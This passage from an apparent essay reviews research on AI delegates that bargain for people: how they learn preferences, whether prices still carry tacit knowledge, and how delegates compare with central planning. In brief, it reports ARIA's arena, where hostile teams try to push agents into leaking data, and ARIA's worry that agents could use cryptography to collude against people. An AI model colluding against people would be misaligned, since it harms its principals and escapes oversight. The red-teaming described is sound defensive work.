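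In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild expects change in three stages. People first use agents for single tasks, then spend the time they save on other parts of their work, and finally rebuild whole processes around agents. He agrees that high-stakes purchases are a natural starting point, but in the final stage much of the gain may come from huge numbers of transactions worth less than a cent, which no human would bother with. Krier's street prices probably belong to this stage.

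Rothschild adds that if the large platforms restrict communication with outside agents, they can keep customers locked in and take a disproportionate share of the gains.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry more about what happens if nobody designs these markets. They classify agent economies by whether people built them deliberately or they emerged on their own, and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They think the world is heading for an unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

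Proponents suggest considering a separate currency for agents, which would partly insulate the rest of the economy and could give every user the same budget. For example, if two delegates try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates, one could give way in return for some of this currency and later spend it on a request that matters more to its principal. The separation could never be complete, because agents have to book real rooms. No company could create this separation alone, because it depends on how everyone else trades.

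ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) concentrates on the technology that would let delegates deal with strangers safely. It uses Krier's example of a pollution fee and points out that nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. In another example, a person shares her financial history with a lender and gets proof that the lender deleted it after making a decision. Cryptography and secure hardware would provide the proof.

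According to ARIA, delegates need to know what their principals want, be capable enough, and be able to coordinate with others whose goals differ. The programme works on coordination, and ARIA believes it can make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

ARIA has backed the programme with nearly £50 million. The programme includes an arena, which ARIA plans to open in early 2027, where agents will run small organizations that trade, make payments and sell real products. Agents will earn points for completing tasks and for following security rules, such as not leaking data, while hostile teams try to make them break those rules. ARIA acknowledges that if agents learn cryptography, they might use it to collude against people.

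### Three different claims

These proposals tend to combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that delegates make bargaining easier, that they represent people better than general rules do, and that they remove the need to agree on values.

**Cheaper bargaining.** Krier expects negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. Software can clearly do much of the searching, comparing and drafting more cheaply than people. But making offers cheaper to send can create more work for whoever has to deal with them, as with job applications. A reader replying to Krier on the Cosmos Institute site pointed out that suppliers often have little reason to use computing power to bargain with individual customers, even if refusing loses them some business.

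Another reader objected that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them shows what people want or can do. Employers used to be able to treat a carefully tailored application as a sign of interest, since few people would write one for a job they hardly wanted. Similarly, a parent who spends an evening at a council meeting to complain about noise shows that the noise matters to them. If every household's delegate can file a complaint without any effort from the household, the council can no longer tell who really minds.

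*The Coasean Singularity?* makes a similar point and expects platforms to restore some barriers, such as a charge for each post. A charge would discourage frivolous messages, but it would affect poor people more than rich ones. Effort is not a fair test either, because the parents of a newborn may be the least able to spend an evening at a meeting.

The objection is weaker when delegates trade. If a household with a right to quiet asks for too much, it may lose the carrier's payment, so its price is some evidence of how much it cares, even if naming that price took no effort. The objection is serious for applications, complaints and petitions, where people usually lose nothing by asking for more.

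**Better representation.** Krier's example of a blunt rule is an airline that serves nuts on every flight. The airline can't tell a life-threatening allergy from a mild inconvenience, and it fears that making exceptions would bring many other requests. Delegates could tell it how serious each passenger's need is and arrange compensation. This requires that a delegate have good information about its principal and that the airline believe it. Easy negotiation doesn't guarantee either condition. Kasbah's agents could bargain easily with very little information about their owners.

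Some people are also easier to represent than others. Shahidi and his co-authors note that a home seller mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things.

Rothschild thinks researchers judge agents too harshly by comparing them with a nearly all-knowing ideal instead of with real people. When an agent misjudges what its principal wants, the principal often doesn't quite know either. He also says an agent's mistakes can do much more damage when it completes the purchase than when it presents options.

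His comparison with real people is the right one for someone deciding whether to use a delegate. But it can't show whether delegates are better than a central system, which could also ask each passenger about allergies and make individual exceptions.

**Agreement on values.** ARIA hopes that a world of many agents will preserve people's "plurality and uniqueness". Trade reduces how much people have to agree on. The carrier and the parents don't have to agree on how much a baby's sleep matters, as long as they can find a price that both accept.

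Krier accepts that personal delegates still need rules about who holds the right to the street and which matters are for sale. Delegates can work out what a truck should pay to drive past a child with asthma only after people have decided that a company may pay to pollute the air. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same budget, which also rests on a particular view of fairness. ARIA lists who will decide system-wide rules among its open questions.

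## How a delegate learns what its principal wants

Even when people have settled who holds a right and what is for sale, each delegate still has to find out what its principal wants. The parents' delegate can quote $15 for a quiet morning only if it knows about the baby and how badly the family is sleeping. That $15 is the parents' reservation price, the least they would accept as sellers (for a buyer, the most they would pay).

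Learning what a principal wants is called elicitation. A delegate can interview its principal, read a description the principal has written, study the principal's past choices, or act first and let the principal correct it. Most systems combine several of these methods.

### Interviews

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Each person's agent, also running on Claude, then pitched the book on an open trading floor and negotiated swaps with colleagues' agents. The aim was for everyone to end up with summer reading they liked.

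Participants also ranked ten books, and the experimenters compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The agents put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as their principals, while a random ranking would get half of them right on average. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but it is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

Anthropic found that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. Proposals for delegates tend to stress how easily agents can bargain, and the bargaining in this market worked well. The result doesn't favour a central system, though, because a program that assigned the books from the same chats would have lacked the same information.

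The experimenters then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. A principal can easily rewrite the instructions but usually can't modify the model.

All of this involved employees of an AI company and books they were happy to part with. Someone looking for a flat would probably talk for longer and mind a mistake more.

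The main weakness of an interview is that it leaves out whatever nobody thinks to mention. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier market in which short interviews became each agent's written instructions, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. According to the news site ForkLog, the agent had inferred his preferences precisely. It apparently had no information that he didn't need a second snowboard.

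A delegate could learn more about its principal by asking better questions. Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have worked on this for years. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) describes some systems that ask new members to rate a few chosen items, and some that pick the items whose ratings would teach the model most. A delegate would learn much more by asking about a novel that half of all readers loved and the other half gave up on than by asking whether someone enjoys good writing, because almost everyone says yes to that.

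### Written descriptions

A principal can also write down what they want. The delegate stores the text, or a list of interests drawn from it, which the principal can read and correct. But people find it hard to describe how much each thing matters to them and how that changes with the situation.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed in their profiles with the articles they clicked on. For 77 percent of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. On average, however, readers had given that category only 14 percent of the weight in their profiles, and their three most-clicked categories together had 26 percent. The profiles were therefore a poor guide to how readers divided their clicks among categories.

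When readers' clicks differ from the interests they list, the clicks aren't necessarily the better guide to what they want. Someone who lists science as an interest but clicks on celebrity gossip may not know herself very well, or she may be trying to read less gossip. A delegate that learned only from her clicks would work against her in the second case.

People seem to predict their preferences better when asked about a specific item. *You Know What You Will Like* found that members of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings of films they had not yet seen more accurately than recommender systems did. The lack of such specific questions may partly explain the modest score in Project Swap, where the chat was about what people like to read and the agent had to infer what they would think of each book. A delegate can't ask about thousands of flats without defeating its purpose,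 but it could narrow them down to five and ask about those.

A system can also draft the description itself. In *CLEAR* (2026), software proposes phrases that describe a user's interests, then looks for events in the user's history that support each one. It drops phrases with too little support and treats two phrases as possible duplicates if the same events support both. The user then reviews the list, because their history can't show whether they endorse the description. Phrases that users add need no supporting history. For example, the parents of a newborn could add "keep the mornings quiet", even though nothing they did in the previous two years would support it.

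### Past choices

A delegate can learn from records of its principal's past choices, which requires no effort from the principal. It takes in clicks, purchases and ratings, and stores either the records themselves or scores fitted to them.

*IncVNM* (2026) shows how the fitting can start from clicks alone. Suppose a page lists five flats, and a visitor clicks on the second, then on the fourth, and then leaves. The method infers that she prefers the second flat to the fourth, and the fourth to each of the three she ignored, which makes four comparisons. A list of n products always gives n − 1 comparisons, from which the system learns a utility function for that user. The method assumes that people click first on what they like most, but the visitor may have opened the second flat because its price was absurd.

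Other methods rely on repetition. Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, assume that the more often or more intensely a person chose an option before, the more likely they are to choose it again. They adapted their model from one that describes how ants choose among existing paths. The assumption is sensible for coffee or music but wrong for cots and snowboards, because having bought one is a reason not to buy another. *ClawRec* (2026) includes a grading scheme for stored profiles that accounts for this by marking a profile down for presenting old or completed needs as current, and for failing to separate lasting preferences from short-lived ones.

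A delegate can search the user's history as needed instead of compressing it in advance. *Beyond expert users* (2026) gave shopping agents a tool for searching a table of the user's past purchases and ratings. An agent could, for example, calculate the user's average rating for each genre, or list ten items the user had rated highly. This keeps detail that a summary would lose, but the table still doesn't record the user's reasons, such as a parent being out of work.

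Learning from behaviour also makes the two designs more alike. *CLEAR* uses many users' data to find which items attract the same people, then uses those patterns to find support for a phrase. A delegate that learned from a single household would have little data. A company that runs delegates for millions of people therefore holds much of what a central system would need.

### Correction after the fact

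The remaining way is to let the delegate act and then tell it what it got wrong. The principal complains, returns a purchase or leaves a rating, and the delegate updates its profile of the principal. This catches mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, such as the second snowboard.

Learning from corrections works less well for mistakes the principal can't see. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that participants in Project Deal could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. If a delegate sells a bicycle for $60, the owner will rarely learn that somebody else would have paid $90, so she has nothing to correct.

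Ratings are also unreliable. People rate the same item differently on different occasions, and their ratings move toward a system's prediction if they see it. A delegate should therefore ask for a rating before sharing its prediction, or the answer will partly reflect the delegate's guess. The inconsistency also means that no agent could have been sure of reaching 100 percent in Project Swap, because people might have ranked the ten books differently a month later.

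### How small errors add up

However a delegate learns what its principal wants, its understanding will be imperfect. The delegate may still be worth using, because it can consider far more options than a person can. Liang (2025) modelled this trade-off in *Artificial Intelligence Clones* for someone searching for a partner, and suggests that the model also fits hiring and buying a home.

Each person in the model is a point with k coordinates, one for each trait, such as punctuality or sense of humour. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the other people are spread evenly through it, and she wants the person closest to her. She can either meet m people, judge each one perfectly and choose the closest, or use a platform where an AI clone represents each person. A clone has the person's traits with a random error in each, and the platform matches her with the person whose clone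 is closest to hers.

If people differ in only one trait, the closest of the m people she meets will be an expected distance of 1/(m + 1) from her. On a platform with an unlimited pool, some clone will match hers exactly, but the person behind it will still differ from her. If the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, that difference averages about 0.056, and meeting 17 people does slightly better. Liang proves that for any number of traits, some finite number of meetings beats an unlimited pool of clones. Making the clones more accurate always helps, even once adding more of them no longer does.

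With enough traits, two meetings beat a search through clones, because errors on separate traits add up. If there are k traits and the error on each has variance σ², the two clones' errors add an average of 2kσ² to the squared distance between them. With 150 traits and a variance of 0.05, that comes to 15, or a distance of nearly 4, when nobody is really more than 1 away from the searcher. The clone that looks closest is then mostly the one whose errors cancel out the real differences, and the person behind it is hardly a better match than a random stranger. In a simulation with errors of this size and 10,000 clones, Liang found that two meetings did better than the search when there were 150 or more traits.

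Two meetings beat an unlimited pool, but not by much. With 150 traits, the expected distance to a random stranger is 0.993, and to the better of two strangers it is 0.990. The searcher would have to meet about seven million people to expect one within 0.9. The comparison therefore describes a world where nearly everyone is about equally unsuitable and no kind of search helps much.

The result also depends on how the model adds traits. The ball's radius stays at 1, so people differ less on each trait as traits are added, while the clones' error on each trait stays the same. At 150 traits, the standard deviation is about 0.08 for people's differences on a given trait and 0.22 for a clone's error, so a clone would be a poor guide to any single trait or to a whole personality.

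If errors stay in proportion to the differences between people, the result reverses. Suppose traits follow independent normal distributions and the variance of a clone's error is a quarter of the variance among people. The person behind a perfectly matching clone is then about 42 percent closer than a stranger, however many traits there are. With many traits, the better match from two meetings is still barely closer than a stranger. Liang is right that random points lie far apart in high dimensions under many different assumptions, but this alone doesn't make two meetings better than an unlimited pool of clones.

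Other assumptions matter too. The model assumes that a first meeting reveals everything about a person, which a real one doesn't, and that all traits are independent and equally important. Liang accepts that clones could work well if only a few traits mattered, or if a few core traits predicted the rest, but she cites research on couples suggesting that compatibility isn't that simple. The street price of a noisy van involves only one number per household, so it is much closer to the one-trait case, where clones do well.

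As a compromise, a person could let clones draw up a shortlist and then meet the people on it. Liang conjectures that this adds little when there are many traits, because the shortlist would be close to a random sample. The conjecture again depends on clones being as inaccurate as they are in the model.

Liang also compares two groups that are identical except that one has shared more data with the platform and so has more accurate clones. A searcher from the data-rich group is more likely to be matched with someone else from it. The data-poor candidates are just as suitable, but the larger errors in their clones make those clones less likely to be very close to hers. If the errors are much larger than the differences between people, and their variance is twice as large for the data-poor group, the chance that her match comes from her own group is about 55 percent with one trait and 88 percent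 with ten. If the errors are very small, the chance is close to 50 percent in both cases.

### Asking, guessing and declining

A delegate never knows everything its principal wants, so it needs a policy for situations the principal never discussed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract, which can't cover every contingency. In their view, deciding when an agent should fill a gap itself and when it should defer to the person is a design choice.

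Suppose the carrier offers the parents $5 a morning to let the van through. They would need $15 if the baby still wakes up, which their delegate thinks is 80 percent likely, and $1 if it sleeps through. Accepting would leave them $7.20 worse off on average, so if the delegate has to guess, it should decline. If it asks, it has a 20 percent chance of learning that it can accept and gain them $4, so the answer is worth 80 cents on average. That may not justify interrupting the exhausted parents. For a contract covering thirty mornings, the answer is worth $24 and the delegate should ask.

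This calculation works only if the delegate knows how unsure it is. An agent that gets 39 percent of pairs wrong is still useful if it can tell which pairs are doubtful and ask about those. If it is equally confident about all of them, it will make its mistakes without asking. Averages are also a poor guide when a trade can't be undone. A delegate clearing out an attic should check before selling a ring, even if it is fairly sure nobody wants to keep it.

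How often a delegate should ask its principal questions depends partly on the principal's preferences. Shahidi and colleagues describe people who use agents as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Two people who want the same kind of flat might therefore want very different numbers of messages about it, so the delegate also has to learn how often to ask.

Sometimes the principal does not yet know what it wants. *Beyond expert users* argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as eliciting those they already have. A first-time buyer may not know whether she would give up a short commute for a sunny kitchen, and a delegate could help by showing her two flats that differ mainly in commute and kitchen light. But the delegate also chooses which flats to show and how to describe them. If a displayed prediction can shift people's ratings of films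 they have already seen, a delegate could easily shift a preference that is still forming, and neither the delegate nor the buyer might notice.

### Whether to correct a bias

A delegate may also learn things about its principal that look like mistakes. Krier mentions one, the gap between what people demand to give something up and what they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Suppose the parents would demand $15 to give up a quiet morning but would pay only $6 to get one, while the other nine households value it at 50 cents either way. If the households have a right to quiet, they ask for $19.50 in total, which is more than the $12 cost of the detour, and the van stays away. If the carrier has a right to make noise, they can offer only $10.50, and the van drives through. If delegates pass on these figures faithfully, the route therefore depends on who holds the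 right at the start.

A delegate could remove the effect by using the same figure in both cases, but it would have to decide which figure was the mistake. The parents may offer only $6 because that is all they can spare, or demand $15 because they dislike the idea of selling their child's sleep. Neither would be an error, and the delegate could not tell from the figures alone whether the parents had such a reason or had simply grown attached to what they had.

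The safer course is for the delegate to point out the gap and let the parents decide what to do. Similarly, *CLEAR* checks a phrase against the user's behaviour but lets the user decide whether to endorse it. Some people would be grateful for the correction, but others would say they meant $15.

Correcting people without asking is also risky because the delegate may have its own biases. Hadfield and Koh report evidence that language models can show human-like behavioural biases, and they note that researchers dispute whether the models have stable preferences at all. A delegate that overrode the parents' $15 might only replace their bias with the model's, and a bias that many delegates share can distort prices for everybody.

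## Whether prices still carry tacit knowledge when delegates do the choosing

A price is useful to strangers because it reflects what somebody was willing to pay. If delegates buy and sell with an incomplete understanding of their principals, prices may carry less information than they did when people chose for themselves. That would weaken the case for using delegates, because proponents expect delegates to use knowledge that no planner could collect.

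This objection has three premises:

- People choose under a budget, which is what makes prices informative.
- In choosing, they draw on knowledge that they can't put into words.
- A delegate chooses from a model of the person, built from what the person has said and done.

If all three are true, prices agreed between delegates carry only what the models captured.

### Testing the premises

A budget forces people to choose among the things they want. Someone can sincerely praise both a flat with a garden and a flat near her office, but if she can afford only one, her choice shows which she wants more. Delegates face the same limit, because money they spend on a flat can't be spent on anything else, so their choices can still be informative.

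Some purchases draw on more unspoken knowledge than others. *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an opinion piece in Mises Wire, argues that when a buyer pays $12 for something instead of walking to a competitor, her choice reveals something about her that no algorithm could have worked out beforehand. That is probably too strong if she makes the same choice every week. A household that reorders dishwasher tablets uses hardly any knowledge it couldn't write down. A person viewing a flat uses much more, and may turn it down because it feels wrong, without knowing why.

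The piece also argues that when two programs with preset goals agree on a price, the price reveals nothing that wasn't already in the goals. It compares their negotiation to a game in which every player knows what the others want, but delegates don't have that information. A tenant's delegate has her maximum rent, the landlord's delegate has his minimum, and neither has the other's figure. Hayek's can maker also knew his own business before he bought any tin. The price was useful because it conveyed something about his needs to people who had never met him. Prices between delegates can do this too, and they lose only the knowledge that never got into the models.

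Prices still carry some tacit knowledge when delegates do the choosing. A delegate that sees its principal reject four flats facing a wall doesn't need her to explain why. But people may reveal little in conversation, as the agents' modest 61 percent score in Project Swap suggests.

In *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (Knowledge Problem), Kiesling argues that delegation moves the knowledge problem into the relationship between people and their agents without solving it. She and her co-authors studied a system in which thermostats, car chargers and water heaters bid for electricity in a local market, following their owners' settings. Owners put some of what they know into the settings, and an agent can infer more. The rest comes out only when a person sees the result and says, "That's not what I meant". A family might choose to save money on cold evenings, then change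 its mind after the first one. The price of electricity that evening reflects a poor guess about what the family wants, and later prices reflect the correction.

People can correct their agents only if they notice what went wrong. Kiesling warns that they may understand less about why an agent acted even as its results improve. Mises Wire points to online advertising, where software has long done the buying and selling, and cites estimates that fraud, such as fake clicks from bots, takes 20 to 30 percent of spending. Buyers' programs pay for clicks as a sign of human attention, so sellers can profit from clicks that no person made. The price then carries information about clicks, because the programs measure nothing else. But advertisers can compare their spending with their sales, which gives them some means of correcting the programs.

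### Wants that people never had time to act on

People who choose for themselves also leave many of their preferences out of prices, because they have little time to negotiate. Krier imagines someone who would accept loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the journey, and would pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity at off-peak times. Nobody negotiates over such preferences today, but a delegate could do it for them.

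The amounts can be tiny for one person and still matter in total. A household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a night and would pay an extra fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour is offering two cents a night, which isn't worth thinking about every evening. A million such households would offer $20,000 a night, and a power company would have reason to respond.

Krier calls some of these wants "tacit desires", but most of them are easy to state. They have stayed out of prices because acting on them takes effort. He also writes that people reveal tacit knowledge only through their choices in a market, which is hard to reconcile with his hope that delegates will learn it from conversations.

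His reply is still a good one where no market exists. An hour of quiet on the van's street now has no price, so even a delegate with a rough idea of what its household wants would add information. In the market for flats, people already look carefully and use judgment they can't explain, so a delegate that took over the whole decision could easily make prices less informative.

### When mistakes cancel out

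Delegates will make mistakes in both kinds of market. Hadfield and Koh point out that a delegate that misjudges its principal will buy the wrong things even if prices are accurate. The mistakes may also move prices away from what people want. They won't distort prices if markets are large enough that each buyer has little effect on prices, and if the mistakes are independent and average zero.

Suppose 50 units of a good are for sale and 100 buyers each want one. The first buyer values a unit at $1, the second at $2, and so on up to $100. At a price between $50 and $51, exactly 50 buyers are willing to buy, and the units go to those who value them most.

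If each buyer's delegate misjudges the buyer's value by $10, with a separate coin toss deciding whether the estimate is too high or too low, the price typically moves by only about $2, because the high and low estimates nearly balance. But about five units go to people who value them at $41 to $50 instead of people who value them at $51 to $60. Each of these units loses $10 of value on average, for a total loss of about $50 out of the $3,775 that all the units would have been worth to the buyers who value them most.

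Enlarging the market to 10,000 buyers and 5,000 units would steady the price, almost always keeping it between $50 and $51, but about 500 units would still go to the wrong buyers.

If every delegate guesses $10 too high, the same 50 people get the units as they would without mistakes, but the price rises to between $60 and $61. Buyers who value the good at $51 to $60 now pay more than it is worth to them. Together, the 50 buyers pay $500 more, which cuts their combined gain from about $1,250 to $750. The guesses also mislead producers. A factory that could make one more unit for $58 would find a delegate willing to pay $60 for it on behalf of somebody who values it at $50.

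Hadfield and Koh mention that errors might not cancel out if delegates are biased toward certain marketplaces or if a third party manipulates them. Delegates that run on the same model may also make similar errors.

Tacit knowledge probably adds to the problem. Suppose the layout of a flat makes most visitors uneasy, though they can't say why, and each would pay $50 a month less for it. If their delegates don't pick this up, their bids will be $50 too high. When nearly everyone shares a reaction that nobody can describe, all the delegates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Mistakes about personal tastes are more likely to cancel out, because some people love a feature that others hate.

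Delegates' mistakes don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh (2024) in which delegates' distorted choices lower prices by enough to leave consumers better off overall. Suppose a single seller with no production costs faces five buyers who would pay $10 and five who would pay $4. The seller charges $10, which brings in $50, rather than $4, which would bring in $40. If the delegates of two of the $10 buyers mistakenly refuse to pay more than $4, charging $10 brings in only $30. The seller cuts the price to $4, everybody buys, and the five $10 buyers each gain $6. The price now carries less accurate information about what people want, but these buyers do better because the seller had been using that information to charge them more.

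### Whether AI traders can learn from prices

A delegate may also need to learn from other people's trades. For example, if a flat looks perfect in the listing but rents for far less than expected, a good delegate should suspect that viewers noticed a problem. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI agents can make this kind of inference.

Three agents took turns trading in a prediction market, where a share paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded a target and nothing otherwise. The outcome depended on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass one million. Each agent knew only some of the facts, but together they knew enough to determine the outcome. A formula raised the price when agents bought shares and lowered it when they sold, so the final price can serve as the market's estimate of the probability that profits would exceed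 the target.

There were four versions, from easy to very hard:

- In the easy version, each agent knew one fact, and the answer was Yes if at least two were true. All three were. An agent who knows that one fact is true should move the price to 0.75. The next agent can infer that fact from the price, add its own, and move the price to 1.
- In the medium version, all three facts had to be true, and one was false. The agent who knew the false one could settle the question alone.
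- In the hard version, all three had to be true and were, so the last agent had to infer both of the other facts from earlier trades.
- In the very hard version, each agent knew two facts, and the answer was Yes only if exactly two were true. All three were true, so the answer was No.

The very hard version requires agents to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first agent sees two true facts, can't tell whether the third is true, and sets the price at 0.5. The second agent is in the same position and leaves the price there. If the fact the third agent can't see were false, the second agent would have seen one true fact and one false one, inferred from the first agent's price that the remaining fact was true, and raised the price to 1. Since the second agent left the price at 0.5, the third agent should conclude that all three facts are true and push the price to 0.

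Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models arranged in twelve teams. He ran another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then frontier models. The table gives the probability that the median January market assigned to the correct answer, and the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | Median probability on the truth, January | Close to the truth, four most capable January teams | Close to the truth, April frontier teams |
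|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | near 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | near 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 22% | 17% |

In the very hard version, the typical January market was no better than a coin toss. The frontier models didn't find the answer more often, but they were less often confidently wrong. The share of markets that ended near the wrong extreme fell from 30 percent across all the January teams to 10 percent, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38 to 66 percent. A price near 0.5 protects traders from large losses, but people who look to it for information learn nothing. Developers have released stronger models since April, which may do better.

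The results are weak evidence against delegates, because people struggle with the same reasoning. Galanis notes that in experiments most people manage no more than two steps of it. He also cites a study of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

Many purchases don't require such inferences. Hayek's can maker, for example, uses less tin when its price rises, whatever the cause. The experiment also gave agents their facts in plain words, so it tested how knowledge passes from agents into prices, but not the harder step of getting tacit knowledge from a person to an agent.

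### If a delegate can learn it, a central system can too

In the example with 100 buyers, a central system that had the delegates' estimates could give the 50 units to the people with the highest ones. It would pick the same people as the market, including the wrong ones. Delegates therefore put goods to better use than the central system would only if they have information it lacks.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons to doubt that prices would still carry tacit knowledge if AI agents did the choosing. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now find such patterns in its sales data. AI can also learn skilled workers' rules of thumb from transcripts of their work. Once this knowledge is in a database or a model, copying it to headquarters costs almost nothing.

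Prices set by delegates can carry tacit knowledge only if AI can capture it, but then a central system could have it as well.

A central system might still have more information than it can use, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to loosen this limit too. They extend their model of two cafés to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. Central ownership is then sure to yield more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

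As before, λ measures the gain from joint direction, and α measures how much a manager could secure alone. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process 50 of them, joint direction has to raise the return by about 141 percent. If AI lets it process all 100, a 20 percent increase is enough.

Language models may also extend what a central system can do with people's preferences. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a finding by a researcher named Shi that central matching works well when standard questionnaires can capture what people want, but fails when their wants are unusual or depend on the situation. A homeowner can easily ask for a punctual contractor, but not for one who understands her taste in living rooms. The essay predicts that language models will help because they turn loose descriptions into structured ones. It applies this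 to bargaining between agents, but the same ability would remove much of the reason central matching failed.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move outward from the center. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and a manual covers many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain, and might not need the chain. Goldfarb adds that online platforms already let millions of small sellers share payment and delivery services while making their own business decisions.

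This is a good objection to the prediction that AI will centralize business. It also suggests that a household's delegate could become as good a negotiator as a carrier's. But it doesn't resolve the dilemma about preferences. The carrier's headquarters never had tacit knowledge of what the parents want, so their delegate can't get it from there. It's still unclear whether the parents could convey that knowledge to a central system as easily as to a delegate.

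In slides for the chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that AI may empower the edges of an organization as much as its centre, but they cite early evidence that single agents outperform complicated groups of agents. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, by contrast, reports that putting a frontier model in charge of other models cost four times as much as letting the models compete for tasks, and produced worse results. These experiments are about dividing work among machines, so they provide little evidence about who can best learn what a person wants.

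### What separate delegates might still add

Proponents could try to avoid the dilemma by giving people control of their data. Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over the profile a delegate builds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that privacy law and limits on how companies may use data can prevent large central collections. Delegates would then know more than everyone else because the law kept the information private. People who fear a single database of everybody's wants have good reason to prefer this arrangement. But it gives up Hayek's claim that no central authority could gather the knowledge, and it offers little protection if one company runs millions of delegates and stores all their profiles.

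Prices help with privacy because they reveal little. The parents' delegate can quote $15 without mentioning a baby. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, no other method of reaching an efficient outcome needs less communication than competitive prices. One condition is that there are no externalities, so the theorem doesn't cover the van's noise.

Delegates have a clearer advantage in getting people to tell the truth. If a central system routes vans according to how much harm households report, and complaining is free, every household has a reason to exaggerate. The parents have much less reason to mislead their own delegate, because they would lose out themselves, as long as the delegate is loyal to them. If they tell it that a quiet morning is worth $100 when it is worth $15, it will turn down a $40 offer that they would have liked.

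But the delegate still has a reason to exaggerate when it deals with the carrier. Ova cites a 1983 result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite for the simplest case, with one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value. If taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidizes the deal, no set of rules can in general ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. Delegates therefore make it easier to get honest information from the person they represent, but not from the other side of a bargain. In Galanis's markets, letting agents post public comments didn't make prices more accurate, and agents usually held back information they had written in their private notes.

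A central system could also discourage exaggeration, for instance by making households that demand quiet pay part of the cost of the detour. It would then be using prices, as Lange proposed, and the two designs would be more alike.

Speed seems to be a weaker argument for delegates. Gogoll treats reaction time as a separate part of Hayek's case, since conditions may change while information travels to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that distance can require local decisions. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. But a message from a house to a data centre takes a fraction of a second. When a baby starts sleeping through the night, most of the delay in passing on that news comes before the parents mention it or a device detects it. Being local would therefore help a delegate only if people kept it better informed than they would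 a central system.

Wants that form only when a person chooses are a problem for both designs. Mises Wire accepts this and concludes that trade between agents is closer to central planning than to a market. It recommends that people approve important purchases themselves. If a delegate finds two suitable flats and leaves the choice to its principal, her preference can still form when she sees them. But a central system could show her the same flats, so this is mainly an argument for leaving some choices to people.

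### Choosing without a budget

Ova's main argument against planning would, if correct, rule out replacing prices with a central system, however capable its AI. He claims that nobody can find out people's true preferences and costs unless they choose under a binding budget. When people can claim anything without paying for it and their claims affect who gets what, they exaggerate, and the reports become useless. Charging them for what they claim would bring back prices. He also argues that some of the information doesn't exist until a person has to give something up, so even an honest person couldn't report it beforehand.

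Ova argues that an AI planning model would learn from records of what people bought when their money was limited. If the planner abolished prices, people would stop producing these records, and the model would lose the data it depends on. Ova calls this an argument, not a theorem. He says a working method of learning true preferences without binding budgets would refute it, but faster computers would not.

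The claim about budgets is convincing, but budgets don't have to be in money. Ova discusses queues, where people give up time to get a good. Suppose the state caps the price of a good at $10 when the market price would be $16, and people value their time at $12 an hour. The queue will grow until the wait is half an hour, which makes up the missing $6. People's willingness to wait reveals something about what they want, but the time is wasted because nobody receives the $6. A central system could avoid this waste by giving everyone the same number of points to spend. Ova could answer that the number of points needed for each good is itself a price. But then his argument applies only to planning without any prices, and he accepts that it doesn't cover schemes like Lange's.

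Ova's argument, like Davidson's about planning inside companies, is weaker against a central system that only sets the values of AI assistants, because people would still make choices that the system could learn from.

Delegates could run short of data on what people choose for themselves. Suppose a delegate wrongly concludes that a family prefers oat milk and orders it every week, and the family drinks it without complaining. After a year, the records contain fifty purchases that seem to confirm the preference, though the delegate made all of them. If most households shopped this way, prices and sales figures would increasingly reflect delegates' assumptions about people. A delegate could reduce the risk by leaving one order in ten to the family. This would take some of the family's time, but it would provide evidence independent of the delegate's guesses.

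## Bargaining between two delegates

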